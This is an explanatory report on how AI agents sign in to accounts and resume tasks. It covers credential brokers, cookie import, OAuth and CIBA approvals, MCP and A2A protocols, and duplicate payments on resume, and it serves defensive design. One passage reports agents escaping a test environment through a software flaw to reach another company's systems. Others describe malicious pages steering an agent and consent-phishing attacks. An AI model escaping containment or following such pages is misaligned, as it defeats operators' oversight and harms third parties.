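A secure form still requires the account holder to know or find her password, but a credential broker removes that step. On 22 October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which lets an agent request a login from the user's password manager. Its partners include Meta (Muse), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT Work and dots), and the company behind Grok Bot. Not every connection was ready that day; Anthropic's product chief said 1Password would "soon" complete sign-ins for the agent Claude Duet.

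When an agent reaches a login form, it identifies itself to 1Password with its own digital key. The user sees which login the agent is requesting and why, and approves or refuses on her own device. If she approves, 1Password fills in the form directly and the agent continues in the signed-in account.

*About the security of 1Password for Claude* gives far more technical detail about a version for Claude that runs on a Mac. The 1Password and Claude desktop apps first have to pair. 1Password has the operating system verify the Claude app's digital signature, which shows who published it, and checks that the app is on a list of trusted partners. After that, each agent session gets its own cryptographic keys, and a login that the user approves for one session is invisible to the others.

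1Password treats the text of an agent's request as an unverified claim. It uses the text to search for matching logins and shows it to the user, but the text alone can't release anything. If a malicious page persuades the agent to request the wrong login, the user still gets a prompt and can refuse it or choose a different login from the one 1Password suggests.

The riskiest moment is the fill itself, because the password then briefly exists in the page. 1Password handles it in this order:

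1. The agent stops reading and tracking the page.
2. 1Password checks that the page matches a website saved with that login, and fills in the details.
3. It submits the form and verifies that the submission happened.
4. If the submission failed, it clears the fields.
5. It reports success or failure, and the agent looks at the page again.

The address check gives the broker an advantage over a form or a takeover. If the agent has landed on a forged copy of the supplier's website at a similar address, 1Password won't fill in the password, even if the account holder has approved the request. Passkeys offer similar protection.

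The agent can still see the title of each approved login, the username or email address, and the websites saved with it. The 1Password browser extension also keeps the approved login encrypted in memory until the agent finishes its task, the browser closes or nine hours pass. 1Password's protection ends once the login form is gone, and the company says it doesn't control what the agent does in the account.

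The broker can handle fewer kinds of check than a person who takes over the browser. According to 1Password's setup guide for Claude, this version fills in usernames, passwords and one-time codes stored with a login. It doesn't support passkeys, and websites that use a button such as "Sign in with Google" may not work. On the household's errand, 1Password could enter the supplier's password but not the texted code. If the supplier accepted codes from an authenticator app and she had saved the key for those codes in 1Password, it could fill in both the password and the code after a single approval.

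On a Mac, the secret doesn't pass through 1Password's or Anthropic's servers on its way to the form. With a cloud browser, the form is on somebody else's computer. 1Password's developer documentation describes an early-access version for Browserbase, in which the 1Password extension runs inside the remote browser. An encrypted channel carries the login from the user's device to the extension, which enters it in the page. 1Password says nobody can read the login along the way, but the password still ends up in a web page on Browserbase's machine, much as a password entered through OpenAI's secure form ends up on OpenAI's.

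The remote version also has a small privacy leak, because Browserbase may be able to tell that the user has a login matching a request even if she refuses it. This hardly matters for an electricity supplier, but she may want to hide that she has an account with a clinic or a dating site.

### Reusing an existing login

The last design avoids the login page by importing cookies from the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a browser inside the company's desktop app, which Claude operates in a panel beside the task. When this browser first opens, the user can pick one of her own browsers to import from, such as Chrome or Firefox, remove any websites she doesn't want to share, and confirm. The import doesn't work with Safari, and on Windows it works only with Firefox.

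If the account holder logged in to her electricity account that morning, the import copies the supplier's cookie along with her other cookies. Claude's browser can then open the account page without logging in. The supplier asks for a password or texts a code only if the session has expired or its checks detect the change of browser. A thief could use a stolen cookie in the same way, but here the account holder has agreed to the copying.

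Every website in the list starts out selected. Anthropic puts banking, email and sign-in services at the top, with labels that should help anyone who reads the list. A person who confirms the list without reading it gives Claude's browser the sessions for her bank and her email, although Anthropic strongly advises against using the browser for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. The email session may be the more serious of the two, because other services send their password resets there.

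Anthropic says that after the import it still blocks high-risk websites, asks for permission before Claude first acts on a site, and checks Claude's actions against the user's request. On business plans, the organisation's owner can turn the import off.

A user can also skip the import and sign in to websites in the panel as needed. Claude's browser keeps those logins too, and later tasks on the same computer can use them. OpenAI's cloud browser also keeps logins made through the secure form. The MacStories reviewer signed in on his iPhone and could then use the same accounts from his Mac.

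### How the designs compare

The table follows the vendors' own descriptions, except for the entries on push approvals and phone passkeys, which follow from how those checks work.

| | Live takeover | Secure sign-in form | Credential broker | Reused login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT agent; Cloudflare | ChatGPT Work | 1Password for Agents | Claude's built-in browser |
| Who enters the secret | The person, on the website's page | The person, in OpenAI's form | 1Password, after the person approves | Nobody |
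| Who can see the secret | The remote browser; the model too, unless the developer stops the capture | The remote browser, but not the model | 1Password's software and the page it fills, but not the model | Nobody sees a password, but the agent's browser holds the cookie |
| Must the person be present? | Yes, for the whole login | Yes, for the whole login | Yes, to approve | Only for the original login and the import |
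| Checks it can handle | Passwords, codes, push approvals and CAPTCHAs; usually not a phone's passkey | Passwords and security codes; a CAPTCHA may need a takeover | Passwords and stored codes; no passkeys in the Claude version | None; it works until the website asks for a new check |
| What stays signed in | The remote browser | The cloud browser, for later tasks | The browser the agent is using | Claude's browser, for later tasks |

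The secure form probably suits the household best. The supplier requires a password and a texted code, the form accepts both, and the account holder can take over the browser if a CAPTCHA appears. The broker would protect her better against a forged page but would leave her to handle the code. Importing the cookie would be the least work, but the check would no longer show that she is there.

All four options leave the agent with a signed-in browser, and keeping the password from the model doesn't limit what the agent can do in it. The choice between them mostly affects the risk to the password, which matters more if the account holder reuses it elsewhere.

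### What outsiders have checked

The claims about who can see a password come from the companies that make the products. MacStories and ifun.de both attribute the claim about OpenAI's product to OpenAI, and neither reports testing it. The MacStories review is good evidence of whether the form works, but a reviewer can't tell from the screen what the model received. AgentBay's test measured whether tasks succeeded, and a takeover can succeed even if the password leaks.

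An outside researcher could test part of this. She could build a website with a login form, sign in through the agent with a made-up password, and then ask the agent to repeat it or look for it in the chat history. The claim would be false if the password turned up, but even if it didn't, the provider might still have a copy in a log that only an auditor with access to the company's systems could check.

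1Password also gives researchers more to work with than OpenAI does. It describes the order of events during a fill, the encryption it uses and the risks it accepts, so an expert could check whether the agent ever reads the page too early. OpenAI says the model can't see the credentials but doesn't explain how its software prevents this. Outside researchers can no longer test whether ChatGPT agent suspended screenshots, because OpenAI has withdrawn the product.

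## Approving the agent's access from a separate device or page

If the electricity supplier has an API, the account holder can log in on her own phone or laptop and approve the agent's access there, instead of giving the agent a signed-in browser. The supplier then issues the agent a delegated token and can cancel it later without making her change her password.

Logging in on her own device also lets her use a passkey on her phone, and the supplier's risk checks are less likely to flag the login than if it came from a new cloud browser.

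### The ordinary consent page

Most delegated tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account at another service with that person's permission. Anyone who has connected a calendar app to a Google account has probably seen an OAuth consent page. On the household's errand, the process would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the account holder's browser to the supplier's authorization page. The link identifies the software, lists the permissions it wants (known as scopes) and includes an address to return to.
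2. She logs in on the supplier's own page.
3. The supplier shows her the name of the software and the permissions, and she approves or refuses.
4. The supplier sends her browser back to the return address with a short-lived code.
5. The agent's software contacts the supplier's server directly and exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The agent sends the token with each request to the supplier's API.

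The code in step 4 passes through her browser, where another program might intercept it, so it has to be useless on its own. The agent's software can protect it by creating a random secret before step 1 and sending the supplier only a hash of it. In step 5 the software presents the secret itself, which a thief who has only the code can't do.

An access token often expires within hours. The supplier may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking her again.

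All this assumes that the account holder is at a screen when the agent needs her. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a set of security rules for banking and payments, notes that the redirect suits people using a device they control that has a web browser. It doesn't suit someone authorizing a payment at a fuel station's terminal. It is also awkward if she gave a cloud agent the errand in the evening and has since closed her laptop.

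### Approval on a phone, message by message

In Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the program requesting access contacts the login service directly, without the redirect, and the login service contacts the person. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives examples such as a call centre that needs to authenticate a caller. None of the examples involves an AI agent, but CIBA suits agents well because the person doesn't have to control the device that makes the request.

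Suppose the supplier supports CIBA and the account holder has the supplier's app on her phone. The agent's software sends a request to the supplier's login service and proves its own identity, preferably with a cryptographic key. The request lists the scopes and has to identify the account holder in exactly one way. It can use a phone number or email address, a token that contains information about her, or an ID token, which is a signed statement from an earlier login.

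The login service replies at once with a request identifier, a random string too long to guess. The reply also gives the number of seconds before the request expires and, in some configurations, the minimum wait between the software's enquiries. In the specification's example, the request lasts 120 seconds and the minimum wait is two seconds, compared with a default of five.

Next, the login service sends a prompt to her phone. The prompt can include a binding message, a short text that the agent's software supplied with its request. The same text is meant to appear on the device that started the request, so she can compare them. Fernandez and colleagues use "W4SCT" as an example. If W4SCT appears both in her chat with the agent and on her phone, she has some reason to think that the prompt belongs to her errand. But if she is out with only her phone, she has to open the chat to compare them,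 and she may not bother.

She also can't tell from a code such as W4SCT what she is approving. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires a binding message that states a purpose in readable language when a business uses CIBA to request someone's details. "Compare your electricity plans" would be more informative than a code, but the text comes from the agent's software, and the login service can't check whether it is true.

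She unlocks the app, authenticates and approves. Meanwhile the agent's software has been sending the request identifier to the login service to ask for the result. It can get one of these replies:

| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `authorization_pending` | She hasn't completed the approval yet; ask again later |
| `slow_down` | The same, but wait at least five seconds longer between enquiries from now on |
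| `access_denied` | She refused |
| `expired_token` | The request has expired; the software has to make a new one |
| An access token and an ID token | She approved |

Polling is the simplest of three delivery methods. In the other two, the login service either notifies the software that a result is ready to collect or sends it the tokens directly. Once the software has collected the tokens, the request identifier stops working.

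The request and the token expire separately. A two-minute request would often expire before someone in a meeting checked her phone. The software can ask for more time, but the login service decides. If the request stays valid for hours, the account holder may find the prompt when she no longer remembers the task.

Newer protocols for agents still have the person approve access from a separate device or page. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an early draft, lets the server that issues tokens contact the person by push notification, email or a messaging app.

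### How agents signal that they are waiting for a person

An agent often reaches a service through another program, which needs a way to signal to the agent that a person has to act. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server provides the tools, such as one that reads electricity bills, and an MCP client inside the agent's app calls them.

When a tool needs something from the user, the server answers the client's call with a request for input, called an elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 version, defines two modes. In form mode, the client shows a simple form and passes the answers to the server. In URL mode, the server supplies a web address, and the user handles the request on that page.

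Servers can use a form to ask for names and email addresses, but they "MUST NOT use form mode elicitation to request sensitive information", which includes passwords, API keys, access tokens and payment credentials. They have to use URL mode for secrets, because anything typed into a form passes through the client and could end up in its logs or in the model's context. Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the apps people use them in, has the same rule. If the app can't open a web page in the required way, the agent may not fall back to a form. It has to find another safe method or abandon the operation.

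URL mode protects a secret only if the client opens the page properly. The client has to show the full address and get the user's consent before loading anything from it. It also has to open the page so that neither the client nor the model can see what the user types. On an iPhone, for example, the specification allows one of Apple's two built-in browser components but not the other. The server can do little to check which one an app uses.

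Suppose the household's agent uses an MCP server that connects to the supplier. The server sends a link, which the account holder opens to complete the OAuth steps on the supplier's page. The supplier then gives the token to the MCP server. The server must not pass the token to the client, so the agent doesn't hold even the delegated token and can only ask the server to use it.

When a person agrees to open the link, the client reports "accept", which an agent can easily misread. It means only that the person consented to visit the page. They might then close it, or mistype their password and give up. An earlier version of the protocol let the server announce that the person had finished. The list of changes to the Model Context Protocol (2026) records that this announcement was removed, so the client now repeats its original call to check whether the person has finished. If they haven't,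 the server can wait or ask for input again.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent gives work to another. For example, the household's general assistant might pass the errand to an agent that specialises in energy contracts. Each piece of work is a task with an identifier and a state. The specialist agent sets the state to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` if it needs the number of people living in the house, or to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` if it needs access to the account. In both cases, the task stays open and can continue under the same identifier.

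The assistant then has to obtain the authorization. If it is working for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state, and the request moves up the chain until it reaches a person, as AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, explains in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). An older version of the A2A specification already had an `auth-required` state for tasks that needed credentials for another system, although AGNTCY presents the state as an addition in version 1.0, released in March 2026.

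A2A standardises the request for permission. According to the current draft, quoted by AGNTCY, the protocol doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. Agents must not treat the change of state "by itself, as authorization for any particular operation", or assume that a credential obtained for one step covers later messages in the same task. For instance, if the account holder approves access to her consumption data, the specialist agent can't treat that as permission to change her contract unless the agent's developer, the supplier or an extension to the protocol has defined the approval to include such changes.

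### Tying an approval to one action

OAuth scopes are usually broad. A supplier might define one scope for reading an account and another for managing contracts. If the account holder grants an agent the second scope, intending to approve one switch to one plan, the agent could switch the household to any plan, any number of times, until the token expires.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), let software describe the action in more detail. In place of a scope, or in addition to it, the request contains a structured description called `authorization_details`. For the household, it might look like this invented example:

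```
{
  "type": "electricity_contract",
  "actions": ["change_plan"],
  "locations": ["https://api.supplier.example/contracts"],
  "account": "household-4471",
  "new_plan": "fixed-12-months"
}
```

The type tells the supplier's server how to interpret the rest. The supplier can show the account holder the same details in plain language and, if she approves, attach them to the token. When the agent later tries to change the plan, the API compares the request with those details and rejects it if the plan or account differs. This requires the supplier to define the fields and program its API to check them.

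AGNTCY goes further with a sample token for an agent that restarts a company's payment service. The token contains the permitted action, the identifier of the A2A task, a short lifetime and a reference to a cryptographic key, and it names the user and the agents involved. An agent that presented the token would have to prove that it held the key, so a stolen copy would be useless without the key. AGNTCY marks the sample as illustrative, and its software doesn't issue such tokens.

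The software does let people require approval for individual tools. When an agent calls a covered tool, the call stops and a registered device shows the names of the agent, the service and the tool. A computer can check a tool's name, but the person's goal, such as "find us a cheaper plan", is written in ordinary prose, and AGNTCY accepts that a server can't test a request against it. The goal can help the account holder decide whether to approve a switch to another plan, but the token can enforce only the details of the switch.

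AGNTCY argues for narrow permissions mainly by citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example is weaker than AGNTCY suggests, because by its own account the agents got out by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and a narrower token would do little to stop an agent that breaks in without one. The household's case is a better example because the agent would be using access that somebody knowingly gave it.

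Even a detailed token proves only that the supplier's login service recorded an approval. A passkey can provide more direct evidence if the server derives the challenge from the details of the action and a random value. The account holder's device signs that challenge, so her signature applies to this particular change of plan, and anyone with her public key and the original details can check it. If someone alters the plan afterwards, the check fails.

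Several companies promote signed approvals for agents. Yubico, which makes hardware keys, has a design with Auth0 and IBM. The identity companies HYPR and Proof each have their own, and Proof calls its version x401. The security benefits they promise are the vendors' own claims. Adding a signature also can't ensure that the account holder knows what she is approving. Her device signs a string of bytes, but she normally reads the details on a web page or in an app. If the page or app describes the action misleadingly, she produces a valid signature for something she didn't intend.

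### When the approver did not start the request

The approvals described so far can all be genuine and still benefit the wrong person. The MCP specification gives an example in which a user named Alice starts a request and tricks another user, Bob, into completing it. Here is the same attack on the household, assuming that the account holder and a stranger both use an honest service that compares electricity bills:

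1. The stranger asks his agent to connect an electricity account. The comparison service creates a link to the supplier's consent page.
2. He doesn't open it. He sends it to the account holder with a message saying that her connection has expired.
3. She opens the link, logs in on the supplier's real website and approves access for a service she really uses.
4. The supplier reports the approval to the comparison service, which assumes that the stranger has completed his own request and stores the token under his name.

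His agent can now read her account and perhaps change her contract. Even if she had carefully checked the supplier's address and the comparison service's name, she would have found nothing wrong. A passkey wouldn't have protected her, because the website was real, and neither would multi-factor authentication, because she would have supplied every factor herself.

The defence is to check that the person approving the request is the one who started it. Model Context Protocol requires servers to make this check but lets developers choose the method. In the suggested method, the link first opens a page on the comparison service's own website. The website identifies the user from the browser's session cookie and redirects the browser to the supplier only if that user's agent started the request. If the account holder opens the stranger's link, the website does not redirect her, because his agent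 started the request.

The service that compares the two identities has to determine both itself. It can't rely on a name supplied by the agent's app, which anyone could forge, or on one written into the link, which a stranger could edit. A program with no website of its own can't read a cookie, so it needs another way to identify the person who opens the link.

With CIBA, the account holder has no link to check, and an attacker who can send requests through an approved program may need only her phone number to make a prompt appear on her phone. *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (2026), which the IETF finalised in August, covers this and related attacks. In it, Kasselman, Fett and Skokan point out that there is no secure connection between the device making the request and the device approving it, so the account holder has to judge where a request came from. An attacker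 can send her a plausible message beforehand, or send so many prompts that she gives in.

CIBA has an optional defence called a user code, a secret separate from her password that she has to give the requesting program before the login service will send a prompt. The program must ask for the code each time and must not store it. This would stop the stranger, but it would also stop her own agent from requesting access at two in the morning. Fernandez and colleagues allow requests without the code from programs that have already established who the user is. The agent's app could meet that condition if it sent requests only for the person signed in to it and identified her with an ID token from an earlier login, rather than a phone number that somebody typed into a chat.

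The IETF's guidance is stricter. Developers must assess the risks before they use a cross-device flow, and should avoid it if they can't reduce those risks sufficiently. They should also require the two devices to be close together if possible. This isn't possible for an agent in a data centre, which is also why a phone's passkey usually fails in a cloud browser. Kasselman and colleagues wrote the guidance for smart televisions, shop terminals and office computers, where the person is normally in the same room as the device she is authorizing. A cloud agent is normally far from the person, so distance can't be used to detect an attack.

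Whenever the account holder is available, the safer choice therefore seems to be the ordinary consent page, opened in her own browser with a check of who started the request. A prompt sent to her phone makes most sense for tasks that run while she is away, but security then depends more on the binding message and the rules about who may send prompts.

### Why this route is often closed

The household gets few of these protections unless the supplier builds an API that can read consumption and change contracts, a server that issues tokens, and a set of permissions to put in them. Many consumer websites offer agents no such interface. A supplier also has little commercial reason to pay for one that, in this case, would mainly help customers spend less.

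Another barrier is that, under ordinary OAuth, a program usually has to register with a service before it can request access. AGNTCY notes that when organisations work together, somebody has to register each agent with each partner, exchange a secret and keep it up to date. That is manageable for a large email provider that thousands of developers want to reach, but much less so for hundreds of regional electricity suppliers.

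A proposal called Client ID Metadata Documents would remove much of this work. The agent's software would identify itself with a web address, and the supplier's server would fetch the software's details and public keys from that address when the first request arrived. The proposal is still an IETF draft, but according to AGNTCY, the current MCP specification already recommends it for programs that haven't registered in advance. The supplier would learn who publishes the software but would still have to decide whether to trust that publisher with its customers' contracts.

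CIBA requires even more of the supplier. It must be able to reach each customer on a device, and its login service must support a kind of request designed with banks and call centres in mind. A supplier that already texts login codes has part of what it needs, since Kasselman and colleagues mention texting a link as one way to ask for approval.

A standard credential for agents could spare each supplier from designing its own arrangement, but the FIDO work that NIST describes is still at an early stage. Until suppliers adopt such a credential, the household's agent will probably have to use the website, with the account holder signing in through the agent's browser.

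## Resuming the task after the person has acted

Once the account holder has signed in and returned control, the agent resumes a task it left some minutes earlier. In the meantime, its software may have restarted, the supplier may have changed a price, and the account holder may have done more than sign in. An agent that continues without checking for these changes can compare the wrong figures or pay for something twice.

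### What has to survive the pause

The agent's plan and the prices it has already noted exist only in its own software. If the software keeps them in working memory, a crash or an update during the wait deletes them, and the agent has to start again.

The open web page is also easy to lose. If the agent had typed a postcode and an estimate of yearly consumption into the supplier's price calculator, the website may discard these entries when it sends the browser to the login page and back. The whole browser session can also end. *handraise* is an open-source tool that lets a person take over a cloud browser from a phone, and it works with browsers from a company called Solari. Its developers found that a Solari session ends about ten minutes after it starts, whatever the agent does, and that Solari's software still lists the ended session as active. According to BrowserAct's *Remote Assist*,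 the page position and cookies survive a handoff in BrowserAct's product, but the company doesn't say for how long.

The signed-in session may also expire during the wait. In case the browser is lost, *handraise* saves the cookies and the website's other stored data right after a successful hand-back. A new browser can load this copy and open the account without another login, as long as the supplier still accepts the session. The copy doesn't restore a half-filled form, and anyone who steals it could also use it to get into the account.

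Facts outside the agent's control may also change while it waits. A plan that cost 24 cents per kilowatt-hour when the agent noted it may cost 26 by the time the account holder leaves her meeting. If the website was holding an appointment to replace the meter, somebody else may have taken it. Saving more data doesn't help, because the saved data can be out of date. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, advises developers to recheck prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before the agent changes anything.

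### The blind interval

When screenshots stop during a takeover, the agent sees only the page before it and the page after it. The agent learns very little from the hand-back. Cloudflare's service reports only whether the handoff succeeded and, if it didn't, a reason. *handraise* distinguishes four endings: the person handed the browser back, looked and gave up, didn't answer in time, or lost the connection because the browser session died. Neither reports what the person did in the browser.

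The account holder may only have signed in, or she may also have switched to paperless billing. She may have signed in to the account she manages for her mother's flat. If she saw a good offer and changed the plan herself, the agent mistakes the new plan for the old one and reports that there is nothing to save.

People differ in how much they do before they return control, so an agent that assumes everyone has the same habit will be wrong about some of its users. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with the help of a browser agent called CowPilot. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. The researchers grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and whether the agent acted again afterwards. One group stepped in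 rarely and late, and tended to keep control and finish the task. Another stepped in earlier and consistently handed control back.

The study found four groups among only 20 people, which is too small a sample to show how common each habit is. Participants mostly stepped in to correct the agent or refine what they wanted, although some took over for CAPTCHAs. The paper's figures for human work are also inconsistent. It reports averages of 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 per self-chosen task, but its total of 1,476 human steps over 400 tasks would mean nearly four per task.

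An agent could avoid the blind interval if its software recorded what the person did. CowPilot records the person's actions and gives them to the agent when it resumes, according to *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026). But at a login, a full record would include the password. A developer could instead record which pages the person opened and which buttons she clicked, but none of the text she typed. The record would then show the agent that she had visited the page for changing plans, without exposing any secret.

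The agent's own actions can add to the confusion. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that a takeover works well only if the system properly handles actions already under way. If the agent clicked "Get a quote" just before the account holder took over, the quote might load while she was signing in, and the agent might attribute it to her. *OpenGCUA* (2026), which covers agents that share a computer with their user, warns against the opposite mistake of attributing every change to the agent's own actions.

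### Finding out what changed

The simplest remedy is for the agent to look at the page again. After a successful takeover, *handraise* sends the model a short instruction to re-read the page and continue. A fresh screenshot would show the household's agent that the login had worked, but not that the account holder had changed her billing settings, because those are on another page.

The agent should also check whose account it is in. The program in Cloudflare's GitHub example reads the username after the login but doesn't compare it with anything, so it would continue even if the account were the wrong one. On the supplier's website, the agent could compare the address on the contract with the address the account holder gave when she set the task.

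The agent can also ask the person whether she changed anything besides signing in. Answering takes a few seconds and can reveal changes on pages that the agent would never open. She may forget something, so the agent should check her answer on the website where it can. LangChain gives similar advice for approvals that happen in another system. When the person returns, the program should look up the actual status of the request instead of assuming that it was approved. If the approval is still pending, the program should pause again and not submit a new request.

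The most thorough remedy is to check the whole goal again. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a system called TaskVM that describes a task by three sets of facts:

- the desired state, which the agent has permission to bring about;
- the facts to preserve, which must stay as they are;
- the observed state, which the applications currently show on the screen.

For the household, the desired state might be a particular 12-month plan, and the facts to preserve might include the bank account and billing address. TaskVM treats the task as complete only if the observed state matches both. A separate verifier checks this from fresh screenshots, without seeing the reasoning of the agent that did the work. If somebody else changes a value in the meantime, TaskVM shows the difference as a conflict and asks the user to resolve it. If the account holder had changed the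 plan, TaskVM could therefore ask about the change before the agent overwrote it.

One of the verifier's rules requires evidence that a change happened, which keeps an agent from getting credit for something that was already true. This could cause trouble after a takeover. If the account holder had already switched the plan herself, the goal would be met without any action by the agent, and a strict verifier might not close the task.

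Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with a chat interface in a study with 37 participants, who reported more control over recovery and more trust in the agent when using TaskVM. Both interfaces replayed the same execution, so the study measured how people felt about the result, not whether TaskVM improved it. In a separate automated test on 36 tasks, TaskVM complied better with the stated goals and limits but used more computing resources. The verifier can check only what appears on a screen.

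### How well agents cope with a change in mid-task

Looking at the page again only helps if the agent acts on what it finds. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) describes an agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave it a different starting point. In the failed run, the old starting point remained in the map's form, and the agent reported times for the old route. In the successful run, the agent corrected the form and had the map recalculate the route before answering. The household's agent likewise has to correct the price calculator and run it again when it finds, after the login, that the real yearly consumption differs from the estimate it entered.

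One experiment tested six models from the 2025 generation on 165 web tasks. The researchers rewrote each request so that something was missing, wrong or superfluous. They ran each task once to count the actions it took, then ran it again and inserted the user's correction 60% of the way through. When the correction added a missing requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within 30. Mistral Large 3 completed about 23% within 30. Success rates rose mostly in the first ten actions after the correction, then levelled off.

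Zou and colleagues also spread the missing information over as many as three messages. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Model | No message | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
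| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.9% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

Every message contained something the agent needed, so an agent that received fewer messages was working from an incomplete request. The results therefore don't show that interruptions help agents. A fairer comparison would give another agent the full request at the start, but the paper's main results don't include this comparison. Without it, we can't tell how many failures came from the interruption and how many from tasks that were too hard.

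The paired runs give a better idea of the harm. When the message added a requirement, it turned a success into a failure in only one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model. In 73 to 124 tasks, the agent failed with or without the message. Newer models may well do better at both.

In these tests the user sent messages but never touched the browser, so they are an imperfect guide to a takeover. Two other tests come closer. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), an expert can take control of professional software, correct something and hand control back, and the agent has to continue from the changed environment. In *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a simulated user edits shared files while the agent works. The agent sees the edited files and the user's public messages, but not the user's private goals. It may have to re-read files and redo work that depended on them.

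### Saving and restoring the task

To survive a long wait, the agent's software has to save its state somewhere durable. LangGraph, the framework from LangChain, offers a function called `interrupt` for this. A developer divides the agent's program into steps called nodes, and a pause works as follows:

1. The code in a node calls `interrupt` with a message for the person.
2. LangGraph saves the program's state under an identifier called a thread ID and stops. In production, the saved copy should be in a database so that it survives a restart.
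3. The program waits, for days if necessary.
4. When the person answers, the developer's software resumes the program with the same thread ID. A different ID would start an empty task.
5. LangGraph runs the node again from its first line. This time `interrupt` returns the person's answer and the code continues.

Developers are surprised that when a node resumes, LangGraph reruns everything in it before the call to `interrupt`. This happens because LangGraph doesn't save the exact line at which the node stopped. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on the company's forum, a developer asked for a supported way to detect that a node is resuming. The alternative was to split each affected node in two, which the developer called "ceremony forced by the runtime".

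Other frameworks can also rerun tools when a task resumes. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) logs the result of each tool that finishes. If tools A and B succeed and C fails, ADK restores the first two results and reruns only C. But Google guarantees only that a tool runs at least once, and tells developers to add their own check for duplicates to tools that make purchases. In Strands Agents, the tool that asked for the person's input runs again when the answer arrives.

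All three restore the agent's history but don't bring back the supplier's web page or renew an expired login, so a developer who uses a browser has to save and restore those separately.

### How resuming can repeat a payment

Suppose that leaving the household's current plan early costs €40, and that the supplier texts a code to confirm the switch. If the supplier had an API, a developer might write this node:

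```
def switch_plan(state):
    pay_exit_fee(state.account, 40)
    code = interrupt("Enter the code the supplier texted you")
    confirm_switch(state.account, code)
```

On the first run, the program pays €40 and pauses. The account holder enters the code, and LangGraph restarts the node from the top. The program pays €40 again, so she has now paid twice, then receives the code from `interrupt` and confirms the switch.

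LangChain recommends moving the payment below the call to `interrupt` or putting it in a node of its own. Either change prevents the duplicate payment in the example, but a retry will pay again if the program crashes after the payment and before LangGraph has recorded the node as complete.

A lost reply creates the same problem. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) explains that when a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the request never arrived, succeeded but the reply was lost, or is still on its way. The agent can't be sure even after checking the list of payments, because a request still on its way isn't listed yet. If the agent sends another, both may go through. The paper counts this as a duplicate even if the agent later gets a refund, because the customer was still charged twice.

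An idempotency key lets the agent repeat a request until it gets an answer, without the supplier charging the exit fee more than once. The key is a label that the program attaches to the request, and the supplier's server stores it together with the result. When a second request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result instead of charging again.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala suggests testing for duplicate requests by simulating a timeout after the server has saved a request but before the agent receives its tracking number. The agent then sends the same request again. The server should return the original tracking number and hold only one request.

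The method fails if the key changes between attempts. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how an agent restored from a saved copy can generate a new reference number for a transfer it has already made, so the bank accepts the retry as a new payment. Setting the model to be as predictable as possible doesn't prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output. The paper lists reports of unwanted side effects from tools in 12 agent frameworks, including a Claude Code tool that ran again after the user had approved it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows the same weakness in a LangGraph payment step, where one approval led to two payments. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends building the key from the run and step identifiers, which stay the same after a restart, rather than from one the model generates. For the household, the key could be `run-7731/exit-fee`.

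*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measures how often agents do harm when they recover from a partial failure. The study uses recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where agents write blocks of code that make several changes at once. When a block fails halfway through, the agent rewrites it and continues. In a random sample of 200 suspected cases from ten models, database records showed that 145 blocks had taken partial effect. Of the 143 whose outcome could be determined, 30 led to a harmful recovery. Weighted to represent all the suspected cases, the rate of harmful recovery was 24.6%.

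Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. In the rest, the agent deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that searched for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm. Idempotency keys would also miss harm that isn't a repeat, such as a wrong order placed once. These failures began with errors in the agents' own code, not with a pause for a person, so the rate after a handoff could be higher or lower.

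An agent that uses the supplier's website usually can't attach a key, because the page composes the request when the agent clicks the button. If the connection fails after the click, the agent should check the payment history and the current contract before trying again. If neither shows the change, waiting a few minutes is safer than clicking again immediately.

### Pages that change before the click

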